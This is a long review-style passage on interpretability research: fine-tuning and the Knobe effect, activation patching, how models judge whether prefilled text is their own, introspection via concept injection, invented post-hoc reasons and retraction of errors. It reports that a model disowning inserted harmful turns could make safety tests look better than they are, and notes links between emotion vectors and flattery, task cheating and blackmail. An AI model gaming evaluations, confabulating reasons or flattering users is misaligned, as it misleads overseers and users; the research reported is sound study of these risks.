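The gap between intention ratings for harmful and helpful side effects grew in every model after fine-tuning. It was also wider in larger fine-tuned Gemma models, but not in the larger of the two Llama models. In an earlier study, 22 people who rated 20 of the scenarios averaged 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for helpful ones, a gap of 3.15. This comparison is rough because the human sample is small and 283 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 283 people.

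In five of the six models, fine-tuning raised the ratings for helpful side effects too. Mistral-7B's average rose from 3.55 to 6.39, so the fine-tuned model leans towards rating the indifferent chairman's help to the environment as intentional, which most people deny it was. Only Gemma-2-27B's ratings for helpful side effects fell. Most of these models therefore learned to rate side effects in general as intentional, and harmful ones more strongly so.

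The small gaps in the base models are harder to interpret, because a model that ignored the story and picked numbers at random would have no gap either. In the base versions of the study's three main models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B), the average over 40 scenarios had a standard deviation of about 0.6 between runs. If the answers within a run were independent, repeated answers to a single scenario must have had a standard deviation of almost 4 (0.6 × √40). Picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would give only 3.2. The base models may therefore lack the bias because they were barely answering the question. Asking them to rate obvious accidents and obviously deliberate harm would show whether they can judge intention at all in this format.

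### Combining the two versions of a model

Raimondi and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible. They averaged the activations at each prompt's last token for the harmful scenarios and for the helpful ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The differences were small throughout the base models but large in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned ones.

This pattern is weak evidence about where the bias arises. At the last token, a fine-tuned model is about to give a higher number for harm than for help, so its later activations should differ for that reason alone. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, which makes any raw difference look larger in later layers. Fine-tuning also changes later layers in ways unrelated to morality. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and fine-tuned versions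 of Gemma-2-9B and found that their later layers diverged on prompts containing instructions, but not on ordinary web text.

Activation patching provides a more direct test. For each scenario and each layer, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the base model on the scenario and save its activations at the chosen layer.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same scenario, but replace its activations at that layer with the saved ones.
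3. Let the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model finish the computation and produce a rating.
4. Repeat this for all 80 scenarios and calculate the gap.

Changing the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias, that a small set of middle and later layers encodes it, and that changing a single layer is enough to remove it.

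### Does the bias have a location?

Replacing the activations at one layer also replaces the contributions of all earlier layers, because later layers receive information about the story only through those activations. Patching Llama-3.1-8B at layer 11 therefore amounts to running the first 11 layers of the base model followed by the last 21 layers of the fine-tuned model. This removes everything that fine-tuning changed in the first 11 layers.

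Successful patching at one layer doesn't show that only a few layers hold the bias, because it would also occur if fine-tuning had spread the bias evenly over all 32 layers. In that case, patching at the first layer would leave almost all of the fine-tuned model in place and the gap close to 1.60, while patching at the last layer would leave almost none of it and bring the gap close to the base model's 0.24. The gap would therefore have to shrink somewhere in between, and patching would appear to work at those layers.

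Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, make the same point and propose also testing in the other direction. If the first 11 layers of the fine-tuned model contain the bias, then feeding their output into the base model's remaining layers should produce the bias there. The two directions can give different results. In Llama-2-7B and Tülu-3-8B, inserting the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model about a quarter of the way through the layers, or earlier, undid fine-tuning's effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In the other direction, no number of fine-tuned layers made the base model match the fine-tuned one. Another trained behaviour in Llama-2-7B survived when the researchers replaced any run of up to four layers but weakened sharply when they replaced certain runs of eight, because several layers were producing it together.

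*Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes the place where a signal starts to affect a model's output from the weights that produce the signal. Swapping activations mainly identifies the place, so even a successful test in both directions would leave open which weights produce the signal.

The gaps of 0.00 and 0.03 may be partly due to luck, because each is the smallest among all the layers tried, measured on the same scenarios used to find it. Choosing the layer on half of the scenarios and testing it on the other half would show how much. The patched gaps are also smaller than those of the base models, 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.51 for Gemma-2-9B. Restoring the base model's behaviour should have restored its gap as well. The combined model may be giving similar numbers to every scenario because it handles the mixture of layers badly, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell.

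Raimondi and colleagues do not report a control using random changes for the Knobe effect, though one would help. Sharma and Trivedi used such a control with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after being trained on bad medical advice. Inserting the original model's activations at layer 10 reduced these answers from 35% to 4%. Random changes of the same size left the rate between 23% and 39%, so general disruption could not explain the improvement.

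### What else the patch removes

If patching removes much of what fine-tuning did, it should also affect abilities unrelated to intention. Raimondi and colleagues checked this on four standard tests, and the patched models scored about 1% lower on average than the fine-tuned ones. That average combines large gains and large losses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and TruthfulQA (whether a model repeats common misconceptions).

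| Model (patched layer) | Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (11) | MMLU | 63.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| | TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 54.1 | 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B (15) | MMLU | 59.5 | 53.4 | 59.3 |
| | TruthfulQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B (19) | MMLU | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| | TruthfulQA | 45.4 | 60.2 | 55.4 |

Every patched score in the table lies between the base and fine-tuned scores, and several are close to the base model's. Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.7 points on MMLU, about four fifths of what fine-tuning had added. Mistral-7B lost 9.8 points on TruthfulQA but gained 5.9 on MMLU, where fine-tuning had lowered its score. Its average across the four tests barely changed because the gains and losses cancelled out. The patch seems to undo much of what fine-tuning changed, including the Knobe effect.

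The researchers ran these tests at a central layer where the gap was low, which may not be the layer with the smallest gap. The tests also provide no evidence about judgments of responsibility. A patched model might rate harmful and helpful side effects alike because the outcome no longer affects its ratings of intention, or because it has become worse at recognising intention. Only the first would be an improvement, and comparing the model's ratings of deliberate and accidental harm would distinguish the two.

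### Moral concepts in base models

Raimondi and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may already be latent in base models, because they learn from text that reflects human judgments, and that fine-tuning amplifies it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a study of moral concepts, offers some support. It compares seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with their fine-tuned versions. The models have 7 to 70 billion parameters, so most are larger than those in the responsibility experiments.

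The study draws on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, the researchers had a language model expand an existing set of short scenarios to about 200, and human experts reviewed the results. At each layer, the researchers averaged the activations these scenarios produced and subtracted the average for scenarios that break a social convention without being immoral. This gave a direction for that concern. They then tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with the concern scored higher along this direction than control posts.

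Pretraining alone gave the models some ability to distinguish moral concerns. In all seven base models, labelled posts scored higher than control posts for all five concerns at the best layer, but the separation was modest. A random labelled post outscored a random control post more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the average for the best base model was 66%. These figures may be slightly high because they come from the best layer for each concern.

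Fine-tuning changed the models in different ways. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B, but reduced it for all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the directions more consistent in the Llama models. In Llama-3.1-8B, control posts wrongly scored higher than labelled ones in 33% of layers before fine-tuning, but in only 4% afterwards. Steering along the directions changed answers to a moral questionnaire more after fine-tuning in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but less in the Qwen models.

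These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly reshapes moral distinctions that a model already has. The Knobe effect may develop differently, because recognising that a post is about care is different from judging whether someone caused harm on purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both studies, fine-tuning increased both the separation for care and the Knobe gap, but one model can't establish a link. The Qwen models would make a better test. If a sharper representation of care produces the Knobe effect, fine-tuning should increase the gap less in Qwen2.5-7B, where that representation became weaker.

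### Changing the representation or the answer

Fine-tuning could also produce the Knobe effect by changing how a model uses its representations of harm and intention when it answers, without changing the representations themselves. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found changes of this kind in other judgments. Probes detected whether negated statements were true with near-perfect accuracy in both base and fine-tuned models, but several base models answered badly when asked, and fine-tuning largely corrected their answers. In the chairman case, this would mean that a base model represents the harm, but this representation does not affect its rating.

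Laubrock also shows that such a change may need little training. In one experiment, a model learned from about 2,000 labelled examples to judge whether news articles were written by a person or an AI. Its answers improved on other newspaper texts and on textbook summaries, but on chat messages it began to rate human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. Results from probes on the texts themselves changed little. Training a model on a modest number of examples in which an assistant condemns careless people could similarly affect how the model rates intention, though nobody has tested this.

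Studies of other biases disagree about how much fine-tuning contributes. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found stronger biases in fine-tuned models than in base models, and Raimondi and colleagues cite this result in support of their own. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's data as well as their own, and measured 32 biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. They found, however, that models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data.

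The same exchange of data could help explain why the size of the Knobe effect differs between models. The fine-tuned Gemma models have much larger gaps than the Llama models, but the two families differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning. If a Llama base model trained on Gemma's fine-tuning data developed a gap of nearly 4 points, the data would be the likely cause. If the gap stayed near 1.6, that would suggest the difference comes from something Llama learned, or failed to learn, in pretraining.

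## How a model decides whether an output was its own doing

So far the agents have been characters in stories or other AI systems. When a model is itself one of the agents, it first has to determine whether it produced the output. This isn't always obvious, because some services let a user write the first words of the model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and the model continues as if it had written them. Researchers call such text a prefill.

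A standard language model has no record of who wrote a word. Unless someone edits the model's activations, they depend at each token only on the tokens up to that point. A word the model generated and the same word typed by a user at the same point in the same text therefore produce identical activations, so the model can only estimate how likely it was to have written the word.

A model could judge in two ways whether an output was its own. Suppose a user shows a model a sentence about a lighthouse, asks which word comes to mind, and fills in "bread" as the model's reply. If the user then asks whether the model meant that, the model could reread the sentence and work out again what it would have said, roughly as an outsider would, and find that "sea" was far likelier than "bread". Or it could use the prediction of the next word that its activations already held just before the reply. The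 prefill replaced the word but left that prediction in place, and later tokens can still reach it through attention, so the model would be using a trace of what it was about to say.

### Putting a word in Claude's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models consult such traces. The experiment, which Anthropic first published online in 2025, has three steps.

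1. The user shows the model a sentence and asks which word comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in the reply with a random, unrelated word.
3. The user asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

Claude normally calls the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation with concept injection, a method that steers the model with a vector for a known concept and asks it about its own state or past output. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Lindsey added this vector to the activations at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word.

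With this edit, Claude Opus 4.1 would accept the word as intended and make up a reason why it had come to mind. In the "bread" example, the reason was so strange that the model partly retracted it.

Lindsey measured the effect on 50 random sentence-word pairs, using the "apology rate", the share of replies in which the model says the word was accidental or unintentional. "Apology" here means disowning an output, not admitting a factual error. A reply that first says the word was intentional and then backs away from that does not count. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the replies.

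Comparing different injections shows what the effect depends on.

| Concept injected | Where | Result in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | The model usually disowns the word |
| The prefilled word | The sentence, before the prefill | It disowns the word less often, at some layers |
| A random other word | The sentence, before the prefill | No comparable reduction |
| The prefilled word | The question, after the prefill | No comparable reduction |

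Injecting the concept of a random word didn't work, so disturbing the activations isn't enough. The injected concept has to match the prefilled word. Timing matters too, because injecting the matching concept during the final question didn't work either. If activating the concept of bread simply made the model more willing to defend the word "bread", that later injection should have worked.

Injection was most effective at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. In a related experiment, Lindsey asked the model whether it noticed an injected "thought", and injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Injecting at that later layer did not stop the model from disowning prefills, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

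Of the nine Claude models in the study, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions in disowning, and many of the others showed smaller ones. Each model's score is its largest reduction across all the layers and strengths tried, so some of the small effects could be due to chance. The models also differ in many aspects of their training, so it is hard to say why some had larger reductions. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the experiment on the same models because they can't access the activations.

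Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the output with what the earlier activations predicted, but did not look for these heads. The experiment shows that the model's verdict depends on activations from before the output, but it is less clear that those activations represent an intention. Because the injection covers the tokens of the sentence, it may have changed how the model understood the sentence. If a sentence about a lighthouse now seemed related to bread, "bread" would be a sensible reply even to a model that worked out its answer afresh. Lindsey checked that the injection had not wiped out the text by measuring how well the model could copy the sentence during injection, but a model can copy a sentence correctly while associating it with the wrong things. Lindsey acknowledges a spectrum between rereading the raw input and consulting a finished plan.

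### How models react to their own text

A model that recognises its own writing might also behave differently when reading it, even if nobody asks who wrote it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for this in how confidently models predict the next token. They measured confidence using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies, about what it would have if it gave one token a probability of 99.7% and a single alternative the rest. On ordinary web text its median was 1.74, similar to choosing evenly among five or six tokens.

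Web text differs from chat replies in many ways besides authorship. For a fairer comparison, the researchers had Llama-3.1-70B read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by itself and by four other chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers. Llama's answers might be more predictable for any model, so the researchers also had each of the five models read every model's answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers.

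The advantage for a model's own text was absent in models with around 2 billion parameters and largest in those with around 70 billion. Yu and colleagues' experiments on responsibility used models with at most 8 billion parameters, which may be poorly suited to studying how a model tells its own acts from others'.

The advantage also depends on training. The base version of OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, showed almost no advantage for its own text. After training on example answers, the advantage appeared only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. After training on preferences between answers, it also appeared when the text was presented elsewhere.

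Part of the effect comes from a simple reaction to predictable input. The surprise S of a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. G. and Lindsey found that after each new token, entropy changes by roughly

ΔH/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

where a and β are constants fitted to the data. A token that is less surprising than expected makes the model more confident about the next one. In chat conversations β is strongly negative, so confidence grows even when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. Steering Llama along directions that represent high surprise raised its entropy, which suggests that the model uses this signal.

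A model could react this way without representing who wrote the text. Its own text contains many tokens it assigns high probability, so its confidence would rise as it read. This would be recognising its own text only in a weak sense.

### Swapping the stored question

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B directly whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. They wrote eight pairs of prompts, each with an open request and a specific one. One pair combined "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" with a request to describe haggis. The opening "Haggis is" fits the specific request, but the model would probably have chosen another food for the open one. Chat models tend to settle on a topic early. Over 50 answers to each of the eight open requests, the chat model always covered fewer topics than its base version.

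A model stores vectors called keys and values for each token and uses them through attention when it processes later tokens. In two situations, the researchers replaced the stored vectors for the user's request with those from the paired request, a form of activation patching.

- *A false alarm*: The model answered the open request freely and correctly reported no prefill. After the researchers swapped in the stored vectors for the haggis request, it claimed that someone had prefilled its answer. This worked in all eight pairs, although not at every moment they tried.
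- *A missed prefill*: The researchers prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request, and the model correctly reported it. After the same swap, it no longer did. They tested this on the five pairs where short prefills reliably triggered detection. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict started between 0.56 and 0.99, and fell below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to assess it. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the stored request only when it has to give a verdict. The researchers also split the swap's effect into two parts, one along the directions for surprise and entropy and the other containing the rest. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the second reproduced the full effect. Llama's explicit verdict therefore doesn't depend on the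 surprise signal that affects its confidence.

G. and Lindsey interpret the stored vectors as holding the model's intent. But the swap replaces the question along with any plan for answering it. Someone who thought the question was about haggis would expect an answer about haggis and be suspicious of one about pizza, even if they knew nothing about the writer's plans. The result therefore shows that the verdict rests on a comparison with stored context, but not whether the relevant context is a plan or the question. Lindsey's injection comes closer to separating the two because it leaves the words of the conversation unchanged.

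### When models disown text in safety tests

Evaluators often use prefills to put a model into situations that would rarely arise naturally. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) examined whether models notice the prefills. They began with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept the ones a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn.

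In one study, researchers inserted text into a model's output and measured detection (whether the model says, when asked, that the text was not its own) separately from resistance (whether it returns to its usual preference). When the inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing unaltered text. With the most helpful instructions, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

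Across the eight models tested, detection of inserted text had almost no correlation with resistance to it (r = 0.08). Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual answer while saying that the inserted text was its own. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models detect it more often but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. A model can thus behave as though it rejects a statement without treating the statement as someone else's.

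Whether a model recognises an output as its own matters for tests in which evaluators write a transcript where the assistant has already begun some harmful action, then see whether the model continues. The model may stop because it objects to the action, or because it recognises that it didn't start it. In the second case, it might carry on with a harmful plan of its own, and the test would make it look safer than it is. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about such transcripts, it answered "not me" for 88% of them.

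That figure has no proper baseline. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really misbehaved in this way, so they couldn't measure how often it would deny its own misconduct. It may deny writing the harmful turns because it expects itself to behave well, in which case it would also deny the ones it had written.

On ordinary programming tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Wang and colleagues suggest that these answers mix judgments of authorship with judgments of credit. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly every transcript, including most of its own successful ones. Trivial clues also affected the verdicts. The testing software had inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a reason for its verdict. Removing the tags changed the results substantially.

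In a more controlled test, 14 models saw the same conversations from public datasets, with some assistant turns replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers only asked the models to continue these conversations, the models almost never objected to the replaced turns, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

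### Does unlikely text explain the verdicts?

To recognise a prefill, a model must judge what it would have written. Researchers disagree about whether that judgment involves introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. A model that uses only the text has no more information about who wrote it than an outsider does.

A model seems to judge whether it wrote a text largely by how well the style matches its usual voice. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B summarise news articles while playing 22 characters, then asked the model in its normal assistant role whether it had written each summary. On average, it gave a probability of 0.89 to having written the librarian's summaries but only 0.05 to the pirate's, although the same model had written both. The more uncertain the assistant was when reading a character's text, compared with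 the character itself, the less it claimed that text (a correlation of −0.81). It also confidently claimed summaries written by its base version.

The model labelled famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence as not its own, even though it has memorised them and they are highly predictable to it. It therefore doesn't count all predictable text as its own. But it could reject these passages without access to a past plan, by recognising them as someone else's.

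Many models are poor at recognizing their own text out of context. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models on text written by all ten. Most scored below the 90% accuracy they would have achieved by always answering "not mine", assuming each model wrote an equal share. Some claimed large amounts of text regardless of who wrote it. Yet *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use a model's activations to distinguish that model's summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. The activations may contain information that the model doesn't use when asked, as with some of the attribution dimensions. It is also easier to distinguish a model's text from a person's than from another model's.

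Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The model must be unable to get the answer from its input alone, and its report must rest on a representation of its own state, not just on the state itself. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded some length could reliably detect injections without having any representation of its own state.

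Singh and colleagues also tested whether models that report injected "thoughts" are responding to the injection specifically or to anything unusual. In some trials, a prompt pushed the model towards a concept without editing its activations. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The researchers conclude that the models detect anomalies in general.

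The same explanation could apply to prefills, since "bread" is an odd reply to a sentence about a lighthouse. Lindsey's random-word control counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because only the matching concept made Claude claim the word as its own. Claude therefore seems to register whether a particular word fits what came before. But two vectors can match without the model representing either as its own intention, so the second condition is still not met. Lindsey also says the experiments do not directly demonstrate such a representation.

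Other experiments show that models can react to an internal change that has no counterpart in the text. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to identify the position. The models were right in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept's name into the text without injecting anything. They had selected concepts that the models located well, so the percentages describe favourable cases.

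In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier exchange, and stopped before asking whether a concept had been injected. The model therefore could not have been reacting to a continuing disturbance or to its own altered output. Its probability of reporting an injection was 0.3%, but rose to 39.9% when the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states. With the same explanation but no injection, the probability was 0.8%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation reduced accuracy.

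Models may notice a change without knowing what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald also prefilled an out-of-place word such as "Bread" in the model's earlier reply. Without an injection, neither model then reported an injected thought, so the odd word alone was not enough to produce such a report. At many layers, though, injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself, so only results from the other layers support a claim about self-knowledge.

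These studies concern injected thoughts, and detecting those may have little to do with recognising one's own output. Training affects the two abilities differently. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo-3.1-32B began to detect injections reliably only after preference training, whereas in the closely related OLMo-3 32B, lower entropy on the model's own text appeared one training stage earlier. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) links anomaly detection more closely to ordinary self-report. It finds that components that detect anomalies also help fine-tuned models report signals from their own processing, but it leaves open whether models without that training have access to any information that an outsider lacks.

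### Reasons invented afterwards

Claude's explanation for saying "bread" was false, since a researcher had chosen the word. Models can be persuaded to give similar explanations without any edit to their activations. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 15 models to choose the better of two chatbot responses, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, first called a response unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after being told it had preferred that response.

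Most of the models could catch the false statement by checking the conversation, which still contained their original reasoning. When Wu removed that reasoning and left only the choice, four models accepted the statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected almost every time. In a similar task with 50 human participants, Wu secretly swapped the responses they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many justified the response they had rejected.

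*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows that a model can explain a choice with a reason that played no part in it. The researchers used random sampling to make a choice and put the result into the conversation. The model's later explanations supported whichever option had come up. When the researchers instead gave the model a choice and a reason in advance, it reported that reason correctly. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model intended an output, or even produced it.

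### Authorship and fault

In Lindsey's question, the alternative to meaning it is "an accident", but a person who knocks over a glass by accident still knocked it over. Claude's usual answer could therefore mean "I didn't intend that" or "that wasn't me". Wang and colleagues' choice between "me" and "not me" is only about authorship. In the terms used for the artillery story, Lindsey's question is closest to intention and Wang and colleagues' is closest to causal role. Neither covers what the model knew, whether it acted freely, or what it could or should have prevented. A stray word in a word game also harms nobody, so there is no fault to assign.

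Suppose a user tells a model that a folder contains only duplicates, the model deletes it, and the folder turns out to have held the only copy of something important. The model should claim the command as its own, but it had little reason to foresee the loss. Now suppose someone else inserted the command into one of the model's earlier turns, and the model noticed the command before it ran but gave no warning. The model didn't write the command, but it could have prevented the loss and arguably had a duty to speak up.

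Researchers could separate authorship from fault by independently varying who wrote the deletion command and whether the conversation contained a warning about the folder. An internal signal for authorship should depend only on who wrote the command, while a signal for the model's fault should be strongest when the model wrote it despite the warning. Researchers could then inject the concept of deletion before an inserted command, as Lindsey did with "bread", and ask the model whether it meant to delete the folder and how much it was to blame. If the injection made the model claim the command as its own but left its rating of blame unchanged, the two judgments would depend on at least partly different information.

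## What drives apologies and admissions of error

Chatbots sometimes apologise for mistakes they have no way of checking. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an answer from the other day had been wrong and that they had lost $130. Copilot said it was "really sorry to hear that" and offered to help make things right. The earlier answer wasn't in the conversation, so the user's complaint was Copilot's only evidence that it had made a mistake.

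An apology can carry four things that are easy to run together:

- *Regret*: sorrow that the harm happened. A friend who had no part in it can say "I'm sorry you lost the money."
- *Acceptance of cause*: "I gave you the wrong answer, and you lost money by relying on it."
- *Admission of control*: "I could have checked the date first, and I didn't."
- *Politeness*: a courtesy that commits the speaker to nothing, such as a bank's recorded apology for the wait.

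An apology can contain regret, politeness, acceptance of cause and admission of control, but only the last two concern responsibility. Copilot's reply has plenty of regret and politeness, but accepts having caused the loss only indirectly, by promising correct information "this time". Few experiments measure the four parts separately. Lindsey's "apology rate" counted replies in which Claude disowned a word, which is closer to the opposite of accepting a fault.

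### Taking back a wrong answer

A model must acknowledge that its answer was wrong before it can accept that the wrong answer caused harm. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies this acknowledgment, which it calls retraction. A retraction need not include a better answer, express regret, or say that the model could have avoided the mistake.

The researchers tested three open chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Some questions, built from Wikidata, asked for a person who met two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City. Others asked for the celebrity child of a little-known parent. The researchers collected each model's answers and then asked it separate checking questions, such as where Hillary Clinton was born. They kept only wrong answers that the model's replies contradicted and correct answers that its replies supported. They then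 put each of these answers back after its question and let the model continue writing.

| Model | Wikidata: wrong answers retracted | Wikidata: retractions that were justified | Celebrity: wrong answers retracted | Celebrity: retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

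The models rarely retracted their mistakes, although they knew enough to recognise every one. When they did retract an answer, they were usually right to do so. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves to correct an answer, so these low rates may not apply to the systems most people now use.

A model might fail to retract a wrong answer because it represents the answer as true, or because it represents the mistake internally but doesn't mention it. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained linear probes to separate correct from incorrect answers on three unrelated question sets, then applied them to the activations just after the model's own answers. The probes identified correct answers poorly but were much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. Yang and Jia therefore call the probe's score the model's "belief" in its answer. On this reading,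 the models mostly failed to retract because they represented their answers as true while writing them, even though they could identify those answers as wrong when asked separately. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B.

Steering experiments support a causal link. The researchers subtracted the average activations for incorrect answers in the unrelated question sets from the average for correct ones, then added or subtracted the resulting vector at the last token of the model's answer. Steering towards "incorrect" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, while steering towards "correct" reduced retractions almost to zero.

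The vector controls whether the model retracts an answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct, so steering towards "incorrect" also produced false admissions. In one version of the experiment, the researchers added the word "is" after Llama's answer so that it couldn't stop there. Steering then raised the share of wrong Wikidata answers it retracted from 57% to 97%, but half of all the answers it retracted were correct.

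Steering affects retractions partly by changing whether the model keeps writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama stopped right after its answer in 74% of the Wikidata cases. It stopped in 99% when steered towards "correct" and in almost none when steered towards "incorrect". Adding "is" after the answer to make Llama continue more than doubled its retractions on this set without steering, but made no difference on the celebrity questions. Qwen almost never stopped early on the Wikidata questions and still rarely retracted, so stopping early can't fully explain why models don't retract.

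Yang and Jia also copied parts of the steered computation into an unsteered Llama. Copying attention weights had little effect, but copying the value vectors, which carry information to later tokens, reproduced the full effect of steering on the Wikidata questions and much of it on the celebrity ones. Steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing what the model stores about the answer.

The vector came from ordinary questions with right and wrong answers, so it may mark a claim as false without identifying who made it. Researchers could test this by attributing the same answer to the user and steering the model with the same vector. If the model corrected the user as readily as it corrects itself, the vector would represent error rather than the model's responsibility for it.

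Fine-tuning worked through the same signal, and a model trained this way admits more mistakes largely because it represents more of them as mistakes. After training on examples that ended "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", Llama retracted 85% of its wrong Wikidata answers, and 78% of its retractions were justified. The original probes' outputs now matched the facts more closely, and the original steering vectors still changed how often the model retracted.

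### What the guilt vector tracks

An internal signal for regret would have to involve more than a judgment that something is false. The nearest candidate is the "guilty" vector, one of the emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) extracted it in four steps in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

1. Claude wrote short stories in which a character feels guilty, 12 on each of 100 topics.
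2. The researchers recorded the activations for each story and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged these over all the guilt stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions.
4. They removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, because these had sometimes affected the readings.

The five tokens that this vector most promotes are "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". The list mixes a person's judgment of themselves with other people's judgment of them, and someone can be blamed without feeling guilt. "Blamed" is also one of the five tokens that the vector for pride most suppresses.

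The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user reported taking a painkiller, changing only the number from a safe dose to a dangerous one raised the activity of the "terrified" vector in the later layers. Steering along some emotion vectors changed which activities Claude said it preferred, and the study also links these representations to how often Claude flatters users, cheats on tasks or attempts blackmail.

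The vectors aren't tied to one person, however, but track whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text. In one test, a user confesses that they forgot their mother's birthday and were at a party instead of calling her. The guilt vector responds just before Claude's reply, even though it was the user who forgot. In eight conversations where the user's emotion should differ from Claude's, the readings at the end of the user's message were almost uncorrelated with those just before the reply (r = 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted the emotion in the reply much better (r = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

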